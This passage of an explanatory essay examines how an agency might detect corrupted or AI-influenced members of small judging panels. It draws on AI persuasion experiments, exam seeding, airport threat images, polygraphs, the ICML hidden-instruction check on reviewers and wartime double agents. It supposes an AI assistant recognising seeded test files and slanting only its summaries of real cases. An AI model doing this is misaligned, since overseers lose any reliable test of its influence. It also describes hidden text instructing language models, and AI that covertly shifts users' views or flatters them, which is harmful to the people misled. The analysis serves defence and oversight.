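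The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The kinds of persuader that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number. An agency whose panels use AI assistants could therefore limit how much an assistant writes, though the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

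Much of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a panel had one suspicious conversation, the agency could wait a few months and ask its members again. But someone who wanted to corrupt a panel would probably talk to it more than once, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

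Other experiments give mixed evidence about whether influence grows with repeated exposure. In the quiz, Claude's lead over the human persuaders at getting people to choose its answer started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, influence grew. Fifty people judged the emotion in faces alongside a biased AI that they believed was a person. They classified 50.5% of the faces as more sad than happy in the first round with it and 55.3% in the last. The results may differ because quiz takers sometimes knew the answer and could catch Claude promoting a wrong one, while people judging ambiguous faces had nothing to check their partner against. Panels deciding how much risk is acceptable are more like the people judging faces.

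### Comparing AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll

These experiments measure influence, which is not the same as corruption. If someone drops her opposition to a policy because an AI told her true and relevant facts, she has changed her mind for good reasons, but the change still counts towards the 13 points. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to separate good influence from bad by comparing AI's influence with that of a process most people would accept as fair.

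Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers first ask a random sample of citizens for their views. The citizens then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same questions again. Their study used the results of four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals, such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting, an end to emissions from coal, and limits on how human-like chatbots should be.

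They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, and told them only not to reveal their name or maker. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

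For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. The two were correlated. If they were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% of the time for the proposals about chatbots. They found no significant correlation among people who had talked about travel, so merely chatting with an AI or answering twice does not explain the result.

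It is somewhat reassuring that the models and public deliberation shifted opinions in the same direction. If the models had been pushing people towards a hidden agenda on many of these issues, their effects would probably have had little relation to those of public deliberation. Both processes may have introduced people to the same well-known arguments. But the match does not show that the models' influence was legitimate, for several reasons.

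A high correlation across many proposals can hide an exception. If an AI's effects matched the polls perfectly on all 65 proposals, the correlation would be 1. If its maker then had it push people the wrong way on one typical proposal, the correlation would fall only to about 0.97. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so an AI that moved everyone three times as far as deliberation did would still have a correlation of 1.

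Averages can also agree when people have changed in different ways, since average support for a proposal can rise by the same amount whether its opponents soften or its supporters become more enthusiastic. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after conversations with AI. Opinions also became slightly less spread out after the polls and slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though the increase was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

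The standard has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the briefing material, and the right answer may have changed since the poll. An AI might also give people better information than the poll did, and a mismatch would then unfairly count against it. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. Doing so would presumably also make the comparison much less informative, because a match would then show only that the training had worked.

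Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences overall in how the six models affected people's views. So if an agency gave each of its sealed panels an assistant from a different company to keep the influences on them separate, the assistants might still all move their panels in the same direction. The agency would do better to leave at least one panel without an AI assistant.

### How many people a comparison needs

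The experiments above involved hundreds or thousands of people, and the agency has twenty-four. Suppose that 50% of unexposed people would approve a system and that a persuader raises this to 60%. A researcher usually wants an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

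where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success. With 0.5 and 0.6 the formula gives about 385, and a slightly more careful version gives about 390. The difference between the two rates is squared, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many people.

With twelve people in each group, the researcher can reliably detect the persuader's influence only if it raises approval by roughly 50 percentage points, from half the group to all of it. Suppose all twelve exposed people approve. A standard exact test finds a significant difference only if seven or fewer of the twelve unexposed people approve. If each unexposed person has a 50% chance of approving, this happens 81% of the time, which is about the reliability researchers usually require.

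The agency is in a worse position. If someone corrupted one six-member panel so thoroughly that every member privately voted for release, the agency could compare their votes with those of the eighteen members of the other panels. The difference would be statistically significant only if eight or fewer of the eighteen also voted for release. On an evenly balanced question, this would happen just 41% of the time, so the agency would usually miss even a completely corrupted panel. It also would not know in advance which panel to test, and testing all four would raise the risk of a false alarm.

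These figures also assume that people answer independently, but panel members don't once they have talked. If the answers of any two members of a six-person panel correlate at 0.2 after discussion, a researcher needs 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as many people. Detecting the shift from 50% to 60% would then take about 780 people in each condition, or 130 panels exposed to the persuader and 130 not exposed. An agency can therefore learn from large experiments what a certain kind of AI persuasion tends to do, but it can seldom tell from a vote among a few panels whether one of them has been influenced in this way.

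### Whether people notice that they have changed

Asking panel members whether anyone had changed their minds would be simpler. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman tested how well people can answer that question. They asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later, they brought together small groups of students who agreed about busing, along with one student in each group who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared strong arguments for the other side.

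The arguments persuaded many students who had favoured busing to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers as accurately as possible, and reminded them that the researchers had those answers and would check. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered well, but those who had been persuaded remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, the students who had originally favoured busing recalled having opposed it. They generally thought the discussion had broadened their understanding without changing their position.

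People can also fail to notice when someone replaces their answer with its opposite, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to mark on paper how far they agreed with a dozen moral statements. A hidden mechanism in the clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with one now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and more than half argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer to at least one statement.

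The result suggests that a fluent and sincere explanation is poor evidence that a view is a person's own. If the agency asks a corrupted member why she favours release, she may give good reasons that had nothing to do with how she came to favour it. The result doesn't prove that the participants' moral views were worthless, since some may have held weak opinions or misread the page.

AI can change people's views while they believe they are expressing their own. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an AI suggested one-sided ways to finish participants' sentences about public issues. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, people who had used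 the assistant expressed opinions closer to the AI's position. Most of them did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Warnings may work better when people are openly arguing with an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in short conversations, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. They knew the AI was disputing their answer. Someone who accepts an AI's suggested ending to a sentence may not see it as an argument, and a panel member who uses an AI to draft her written reasons is in this riskier position.

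People's impressions of a conversation are also a poor guide to its accuracy or its effect on their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants rated some models as more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, but the models had about the same effect on their opinions.

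Approval can even go up when an AI risks distorting someone's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over a week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to give users false beliefs, take over their moral judgments, or make value-dependent decisions for them. More than 95% of the ratings they checked against human ratings were within one step on a four-step scale. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some degree of risk was far more common in conversations about relationships, about 8% of which had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms.

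The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. This doesn't show that the users had been harmed, and many may just have liked being agreed with. But if the agency judged AI assistants by its panel members' satisfaction, it might rate the most dangerous one highest.

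Some users did find out later. A few regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers counted signs of actual harm like these, and found that users had acted on or adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They found no clear case in which an AI had distorted someone's moral judgment, which is the harm that matters most for a panel deciding questions of value. They warn that it may still have happened, because a user who has not noticed a change cannot complain about it, and one who notices later may never return to the conversation.

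### What prior records add

The main argument for prior records is that people may not reliably remember what they used to think. Goethals and Reckman needed the original questionnaires to see that their students' opinions had changed. Interviewing the students afterwards, however carefully, would not have recovered the same information.

A record of members' earlier opinions makes small groups more informative because the agency can compare each member's answers with her own earlier ones. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, so about two-thirds of people are within 25 points of the average. Detecting a 10-point shift then takes about 100 people in each group. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variation, and fewer than 40 people in each group are enough. With twelve in each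 group, the smallest shift researchers could reliably detect falls from about 30 points to about 18, so they would still often miss the 13-point effect of one conversation with an AI persuader.

Recording each member's answers to many questions also helps, because it averages out the ordinary variation in her answers. If her answer to one made-up case typically strays about 10 points from her settled view, two honest answers to that case could easily differ by as much as 28 points. If she answers twelve cases and the random variation in each is unrelated, her average would rarely change by more than about 8 points between recordings. This is a good reason to record a dozen cases, even though one general statement of opinion would be easier to collect. The agency should also report each case separately, since a manipulator may have changed her view of only the kind of system he wants released.

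The agency still needs a reference group to interpret these changes, because news during a long case may change everyone's view of AI. It could ask some people outside the panels to answer the same cases at the same times. If their answers change as much as the panel members' answers do, the agency has no particular reason to suspect anyone of interfering with the panels.

If an attacker altered a member's record and the agency showed it to her, choice blindness might lead her to accept the altered answers and start defending them. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who accepted altered answers to a political survey still leaned towards them a week later. The agency should therefore store copies with several independent custodians. It should also ask a member to answer the cases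 again before showing her the original answers, because otherwise she may repeat them.

A large change gives investigators a starting point, but they still have to find its cause. If a member says a particular test report changed her mind, they can check when she read it and whether it supports her new view. If she sincerely denies having changed, her denial may only reflect the ordinary failure of memory that Goethals and Reckman found, and it shouldn't count as a sign of guilt.

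### Whether groups catch liars more often

A panel might protect itself by spotting deception before it takes effect, and some evidence suggests that groups do this better than individuals. In *Group Discussion Improves Lie Detection* (2015), Klein and Epley ran four experiments in which people judged whether speakers were lying. Individuals were right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while groups of three who discussed each speaker were right roughly 60% of the time. The groups' advantage was mainly in recognising lies. Combining people's separate votes did not produce the same gain, which indicates that it came from the discussion.

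An improvement of that size would not protect a panel well. Suppose a source has a 5% chance of lying, and a group correctly judges both liars and honest people 60% of the time. If the group calls the source a liar, the chance that the source is lying rises only to about 7%. An individual's accusation, at 54% accuracy, would raise it to about 6%. A panel that rejected every source it found suspicious would mostly reject honest ones.

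The experiments also gave groups an easier task than the one a panel faces, because each speaker was either lying or telling the truth. An AI assistant that selects true but reassuring test results isn't lying, and a panel reading its text has no face or voice to judge. Its slant may also persuade every member of the panel, and discussion could then make them more confident without correcting their error. Members should still compare their impressions of a source after each has written down her own.

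People seem to become warier once they catch an adviser promoting something they know to be false. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues looked at cases where Claude argued for a wrong answer but the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such a case, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. They showed no such change with human persuaders. The quiz takers could catch Claude because they already knew some of the answers, but panel members reading nine hundred pages of unfamiliar test results usually lack that knowledge.

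## Testing and monitoring individual judges

An agency knows the right answers to seeded items in advance, an advantage that some quiz takers had over Claude. It can use these items to see how a member judges without relying on her unreliable account of whether her views have changed. Exam boards and airports have tested people this way for years, on a larger scale than any panel could manage.

### Marking exams against a fixed standard

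*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes how four British exam boards check people who mark on screen. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these into the answers each marker receives, typically about one in every twenty, and she marks them without knowing which they are. If her mark is close enough to the definitive one, she carries on; otherwise, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking.

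In 2015, physics markers gave exactly the definitive mark to 95% of nearly 2.2 million seeded answers, and were more than one mark out on fewer than 1%. They were too harsh about as often as too generous. But most physics questions carry six marks or fewer, and Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement drops steeply on questions that carry more, probably because longer answers leave more to the marker's judgment. Whole grades follow a similar pattern. Schools Week reports that in a 2018 Ofqual study, students received the definitive grade 96% of the time in maths, but only about half the time in English language and literature.

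Some boards check the marking of long answers without agreeing on a mark in advance. Two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the second examiner is always senior, and the senior examiner's mark stands. In another, the student gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. As with two sealed groups, a difference doesn't show which examiner was wrong, so letting the senior examiner's mark stand assumes that the senior examiner is sound.

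The definitive marks depend on the same assumption. One or more senior examiners usually set them, but the boards keep no formal record of who set each one. An agency would need that record, because whoever wrote the answers to its seeded files would also decide which members looked unreliable. The agency should also check that its seeds are worth using. Rhead and colleagues point out that markers may agree perfectly on a seed because the student left the answer blank.

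### How much markers drift

Because a definitive mark stays fixed, examiners can also use it to measure drift. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research that compared markers' scores with expert scores over successive rounds of a school test. Scoring in maths stayed fairly stable, but markers became slightly harsher on short English answers. On English essays, they became slightly harsher about some qualities of the writing and moderately more generous about others. Measurement Inc. says the total effect on a student's result was less than one point on the test's reporting scale. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking in England was about as consistent in 2017 as in 2013.

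These figures are reassuring about people who mark large numbers of answers under supervision. A panel that decides a few unusual cases a year has much less to keep its standards consistent. A small overall change can also hide larger changes that partly cancel out. For example, a panel that became stricter about hacking and laxer about biological weapons might refuse as many systems as before.

Markers can also drift towards one another. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how harshly people marked an exam essay in five successive periods, while supervisors passed on feedback about their marking. The markers drifted towards the mean, so harsh and generous ones presumably became more alike. An agency could easily mistake such a change for progress, since its members would disagree less often. But the average member may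 be wrong, and the agency could discover this only by testing members on a case with a known answer.

### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports test their X-ray screeners with a technique called threat image projection. The system inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether the system inserted it. If so, she examines the bag again without the inserted image.

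The technique is supposed to improve detection as well as measure it. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb. False threats make targets less rare and give screeners regular feedback. Two recent studies describe this purpose but don't measure how well the technique achieves it, because neither compared screeners who worked with false threats to those who worked without them.

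Airport screeners' scores on false threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. In covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on false threats. But screeners detected false threats more often than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of smugglers.

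Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) examined one possible reason in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one false-threat image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. When 83 screeners examined 600 of these images, they found the misaligned threats more easily, but the researchers estimate that removing all such oddities would lower the airport's 88% detection rate by only about one percentage point.

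A larger distortion arises because the system often inserts threats into simple images, while a terrorist would probably choose a bag full of other things. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simple images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. An agency could make the same mistake by planting a flaw on page 12 of a file, when a company hiding one would put it on page 600.

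Someone also has to collect the results and act on them. The US government's audit office, GAO (2016), recommended that airports send complete threat-image results to the national database, which the rules already required. Wartime spy services missed warning signs in their own agents' radio messages.

### How many test items a judge needs

A screener's score depends partly on luck, since some false threats are much easier to find than others. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues cite a common recommendation that reliability should be at least 0.7 for a rough first indication, and at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 false threats per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481.

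They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Suppose a panel member judges twelve seeded files a year, and each file reveals as much about her as one false threat reveals about a screener. Then k is 12/125, or 0.096, and the reliability of her yearly score is about 0.18. More than four-fifths of the differences between members' scores would be due to luck, and the agency would need almost eighteen years of such tests to reach a reliability of 0.8. The agency could learn more from each file by asking twenty factual questions about it, but the answers would still reveal less than answers about twenty separate files, because a member who misreads one table may get several answers wrong.

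Tests also become less reliable over time. As screeners' average score at the airport rose, the differences between them shrank, and the number of false threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images, of which the airport had to replace only about a tenth each year. An agency that reused its seeded files would have the same difficulty.

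### Questions without a known answer

Seeded items don't help much with questions of value, which have no known answer. If the agency used its most respected expert's opinion as the answer, the test would measure how closely members agreed with that expert. A member who sincerely gave more weight to the people a system might harm would look like a marker whose standards had drifted.

The agency can still test whether a member is consistent without knowing the right answer. It can take a case she decided two years ago, change the company's name and the order of the test results, and give it to her as new. If she rejected a system that gave dangerous help in one test out of a thousand but now approves the disguised copy, her standard has changed. Her prior record might also reveal this, but people don't always apply their stated principles to a real file. As with prior records, a change may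 be honest, and an unchanged answer may have been corrupted from the start.

The agency could also test a judge with pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits. It could write two files with the same test results and public benefits, naming the company it is worried about in one and a rival in the other, and have her judge them several months apart. If she approves the first and refuses the second, the company's name may have swayed her.

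One pair in which a judge contradicts herself means little, because honest people sometimes judge the same evidence differently on different days. If her inconsistencies were equally likely to help either company, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance (½⁵) that five of them would all favour the suspected one. However, if she contradicts herself on one pair in four, the agency would need about twenty pairs, or forty files, to find five that differ. It could find five sooner by pooling the results of a whole panel, but it wouldn't learn which members favoured the company.

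A company's name is sometimes good evidence, because a company that has hidden failures before deserves less trust. The two companies in a pair should therefore have similar histories. Paired cases reveal only partiality toward one company. If someone had persuaded a member that all AI risks were exaggerated, she would be equally lenient with both companies. The agency would be more likely to notice the change in her judgment if it gave her a case she had already decided before she was persuaded.

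### Judges who recognise a test

A member who realises that a case is a test may behave well on it and badly on everything else. This would be a serious problem if she had taken a bribe, because she could build an excellent record by refusing every fictional system with a hidden flaw, then approve the system she was paid to approve.

A judge who does not know she has been misled thinks her new standards are correct, so she has no reason to hide them and will probably apply them to a test item as she would to a real case. The same is true of a judge whose standards have drifted. Seeded test items should therefore detect drift and unnoticed manipulation better than they detect deliberate treachery.

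This reasoning fails if she is being misled by an AI assistant that summarises files for her, because the assistant will read the seeded files too. It might recognise an invented file more easily than she would, summarise it fairly, and slant only its summaries of real cases. Exam boards make seeds harder to recognise by using real students' answers. An agency could similarly use real files from past cases that never became public, if it knew how those cases had turned out.

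Frequent testing can also lead people to mistake real dangers for tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only false images of threats may assume a bag is safe once the system has shown that it contains no false threat. They recommend covert tests with real items partly for this reason. A panel member who discovers a fatal flaw might assume the agency planted it and not pursue it very hard. The agency could require her to write up every flaw in full, whether or not she thinks it is a test.

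### Why an accurate test can flag mostly loyal people

An agency might want to test for corruption directly instead of inferring it from a member's verdicts. The nearest existing example is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes a test more accurate than the research gives reason to expect, and calculates the results for two settings of the test.

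| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Among 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, the test's sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them, about 1 in 200, are spies. The strict setting produces far fewer false accusations, but it misses eight of the ten spies, and about nineteen out of twenty people who fail are loyal.

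The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. If they use it at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors also screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually give patients who test positive a more accurate test. There is no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. The polygraph may still deter some people from spying or prompt them to confess, because they believe it works. But the same belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses the machine records.

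### Testing a panel of twelve

Corruption may be much more common on a panel than spying is in a large workforce, because a company with a lot at stake has only a few people to win over. Suppose each of twelve members has a 5% chance of being corrupted, and that a test of corruption is as accurate as the polygraph at its sensitive setting. If a member fails,

P(corrupted | fails) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.16) ≈ 21%.

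This is far higher than 1 in 200, but nearly four out of five members who fail are still sound.

If none of the twelve panel members is corrupted, there is about an 88% chance that at least one fails the test (1 − 0.84¹²), and on average about two fail. An agency that tested its members every three months and dismissed everyone who failed would lose about half its uncorrupted members in a year (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), if the errors in each test were independent of those in the others. If one member is corrupted, a single round of testing has an 80% chance of removing her, and on average it also removes nearly two of her uncorrupted colleagues.

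In a workforce of thousands, false alarms mainly harm loyal employees, whose careers the National Research Council says an agency might have to stall or sacrifice. On a panel, each false alarm also changes who decides the case. False alarms may fall mostly on particular kinds of people. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can react to a polygraph as liars would if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. A test of judgment would presumably flag members with unusual opinions. If the agency removed them, its panels would agree more often without judging any better. A company that failed to corrupt a member could also try to make her look corrupted.

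The agency would do better to keep a flagged member on the panel while investigators examine her case, and to count the votes with and without hers. If the verdict is the same either way, the flag need not delay it. If her vote changes the verdict, the agency could turn to a reserve member who has read the same evidence from the start.

### Monitoring members between tests

The United States used to reinvestigate people with access to secrets every five or ten years, but it has been replacing this with continuous vetting. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records raise an alert when something changes, and an investigator follows it up. Similar checks on panel members might reveal unexplained money or a sudden debt that would make a bribe tempting. Most of these alerts would have innocent explanations, but an investigator can at least confirm whether a debt exists, whereas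 a suspicious heartbeat can't be checked in this way. However, bank records would not show that an AI assistant's summaries had changed a member's views. For this newer risk, *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes that AI developers regularly rescreen the staff who talk to new models, for example every three months, and interview them when they leave.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

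All these tests assume that the member's judgments are her own. A case at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, suggests that an agency shouldn't take her word for it. In 2026 the conference had two rules for reviewers. One allowed them to use AI language models to help understand papers and polish their reviews, and the other banned such models. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

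*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 506 of the reviewers who were barred from using a language model used one anyway, in 795 reviews. That was about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the total includes reviews by people who were free to use AI, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. For 51 of the 506, more than half of their reviews showed signs of AI use. The conference threw out the offending reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers.

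The organisers used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke the ban on language models. For each paper, they chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the file, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by someone under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review.

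Nobody knows how many violations the method missed. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was 80% in practice, and every offender gave the file to a model and pasted in the result, about 200 reviews went undetected in addition to the 795 detected. But the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the hidden text or rewording the review. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders. Like the polygraph at its strict setting, the method produces very few false accusations, but passing it is weak evidence that someone followed the rules.

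A reviewer who asked a chatbot what to think of a paper and then wrote the review in her own words would probably have escaped detection, even though the chatbot had influenced her judgment. For an agency, this is more dangerous than a reviewer using a chatbot only for wording. If members of several sealed panels privately consulted the same chatbot, it would be a common cause of their judgments that the agency didn't know about.

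Researchers who pay people to answer online surveys have a similar problem but less power to punish cheating, since they have no conference paper to reject. An agency has more control and could put a different pair of hidden phrases in each member's copy of the file. If one member's phrase appeared in a colleague's reasons, that would also show that text had passed between them. The agency would still have to keep phones and computers with outside connections away from members while they work, because hidden phrases can't expose a conversation that a member describes in her own words.

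## Cases in which spy services cross-checked their own agents

An agency can take away its panel members' phones and watch them work, but a spy service has to judge its agents in enemy territory mostly by their messages, which the enemy may be dictating. In the best-known cases, the service failed for years to notice. These cases show in some detail how the checks went wrong, but they can't show how often such checks fail. Masterman (1972) complains in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that the public hears about a secret service's mistakes and almost never about its successes.

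### German agents who confirmed one another

During the Second World War, German military intelligence, the Abwehr, relied on agents in Britain who secretly worked for the British. MI5, Britain's security service, says it turned 120 German agents. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that coordinated their reports. In his 1945 account for MI5, he claims that from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned there in 1944, MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

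The Abwehr could compare its agents' reports, and the British prepared for this. Masterman's committee, which met weekly from January 1941, removed glaring contradictions because the Germans might distrust both agents if they disagreed about an important fact that was easy to check. It also made sure that the reports did not resemble each other too closely. Even a careful comparison was therefore unlikely to expose the deception.

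Sending more spies did not help the Abwehr much either. It often gave a new spy an emergency contact, and early in the war that person was almost always an agent whom MI5 already controlled. This supports the rule that sealed groups should have no contact with one another, even when contact looks like a sensible precaution.

Abwehr officers also had reasons not to scrutinise their own agents. Any officer could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good his agents seemed. When someone in Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him was his chief defender. Masterman saw a milder form of this among his own colleagues, who could become obsessed with the importance of their cases. An agency would be wise not to let whoever recruits a panel or organises its work decide whether to trust it.

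The British worried more about sources they did not control, such as aerial photographs, newspapers and captured soldiers. They also assumed that Germany had several other agents in Britain, perhaps many, who could contradict the double agents. They eventually concluded that there were none, and Masterman thinks their excessive caution made them miss chances to deceive the enemy. An agency could make companies similarly cautious by keeping secret how many panels it has convened. A company that had won over three panels might hesitate to push for an implausible verdict if there could be a fourth. Secrecy would help less against a slanted file, which reaches every panel whether or not the company knows how many there are.

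Masterman was describing his own side's success, so his claim needs support from elsewhere. Intercepted German messages showed the British that the agents' reports reached Berlin and that the Germans believed them. The foreword to his book adds that German records, examined after the war, gave no reason to doubt the British account. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, a post on a researcher's blog, is more sceptical and calls British control of the German networks an article of faith. It also quotes an official history, which reported that Britain's radio monitors had found no uncontrolled agents, though monitors could only have found agents who used a radio.

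### The CIA's recruits in Cuba

On 6 June 1987, the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and defected to the United States. He told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been working for Fidel Castro. The columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and a related column that he gave enough names and dates to convince their CIA sources, and that the double agents' fabrications had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says there were about four dozen of these double agents, and that all the agents the CIA recruited in East Germany were double agents too.

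Some double agents seem to have kept up the pretence for years. The Los Angeles Times (1990) describes a Cuban named Rodriguez who said the CIA had paid him for about seven years while he worked for Cuban counterintelligence. He made the claim while seeking asylum in the United States, and the CIA declined to comment.

The CIA could have learned little by comparing these agents with one another, since one Cuban service directed nearly all of them. Whatever polygraph tests it gave them did not expose the network either. Even a pass would have meant little when almost everyone was a double agent. Suppose 95% of the recruits were working for Cuba, and the test was as accurate as the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph at its sensitive setting, which passes 20% of spies and 84% of loyal people. Then

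P(double agent | passes) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.84) ≈ 82%.

If the CIA had believed that only 10% of its recruits were double agents, the same calculation would have given less than 3%. Clean test results from panel members could mislead an agency just as badly if it assumed corruption was rare when a common cause had already corrupted most of them.

A former senior US intelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded more like a security guard for Cuban diplomats than a major counterintelligence agent, and might be misleading the CIA. But the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reports that in July 1987 Cuban television began a series in which some of the double agents appeared. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the series revealed 27 of them, along with the radios and cameras the CIA had given them. Castro's government had reason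 to exaggerate its success, but no obvious reason to help a defector. Agreement between sources with opposed interests is much stronger evidence than agreement among people who may all work for one side. However, if Aspillaga was a Cuban plant, his interests and the government's were not opposed.

The CIA seems to have learned the truth from a man who had worked for the other side, after failing for decades to find it in its own agents' reports. An agency might similarly learn of an attempt to corrupt its panels from an employee of the company, and it could offer protection to employees who came forward. This would not work if an AI system had slanted its summaries without anyone at the company intending it, because no one would have anything to confess.

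### Warnings that London ignored

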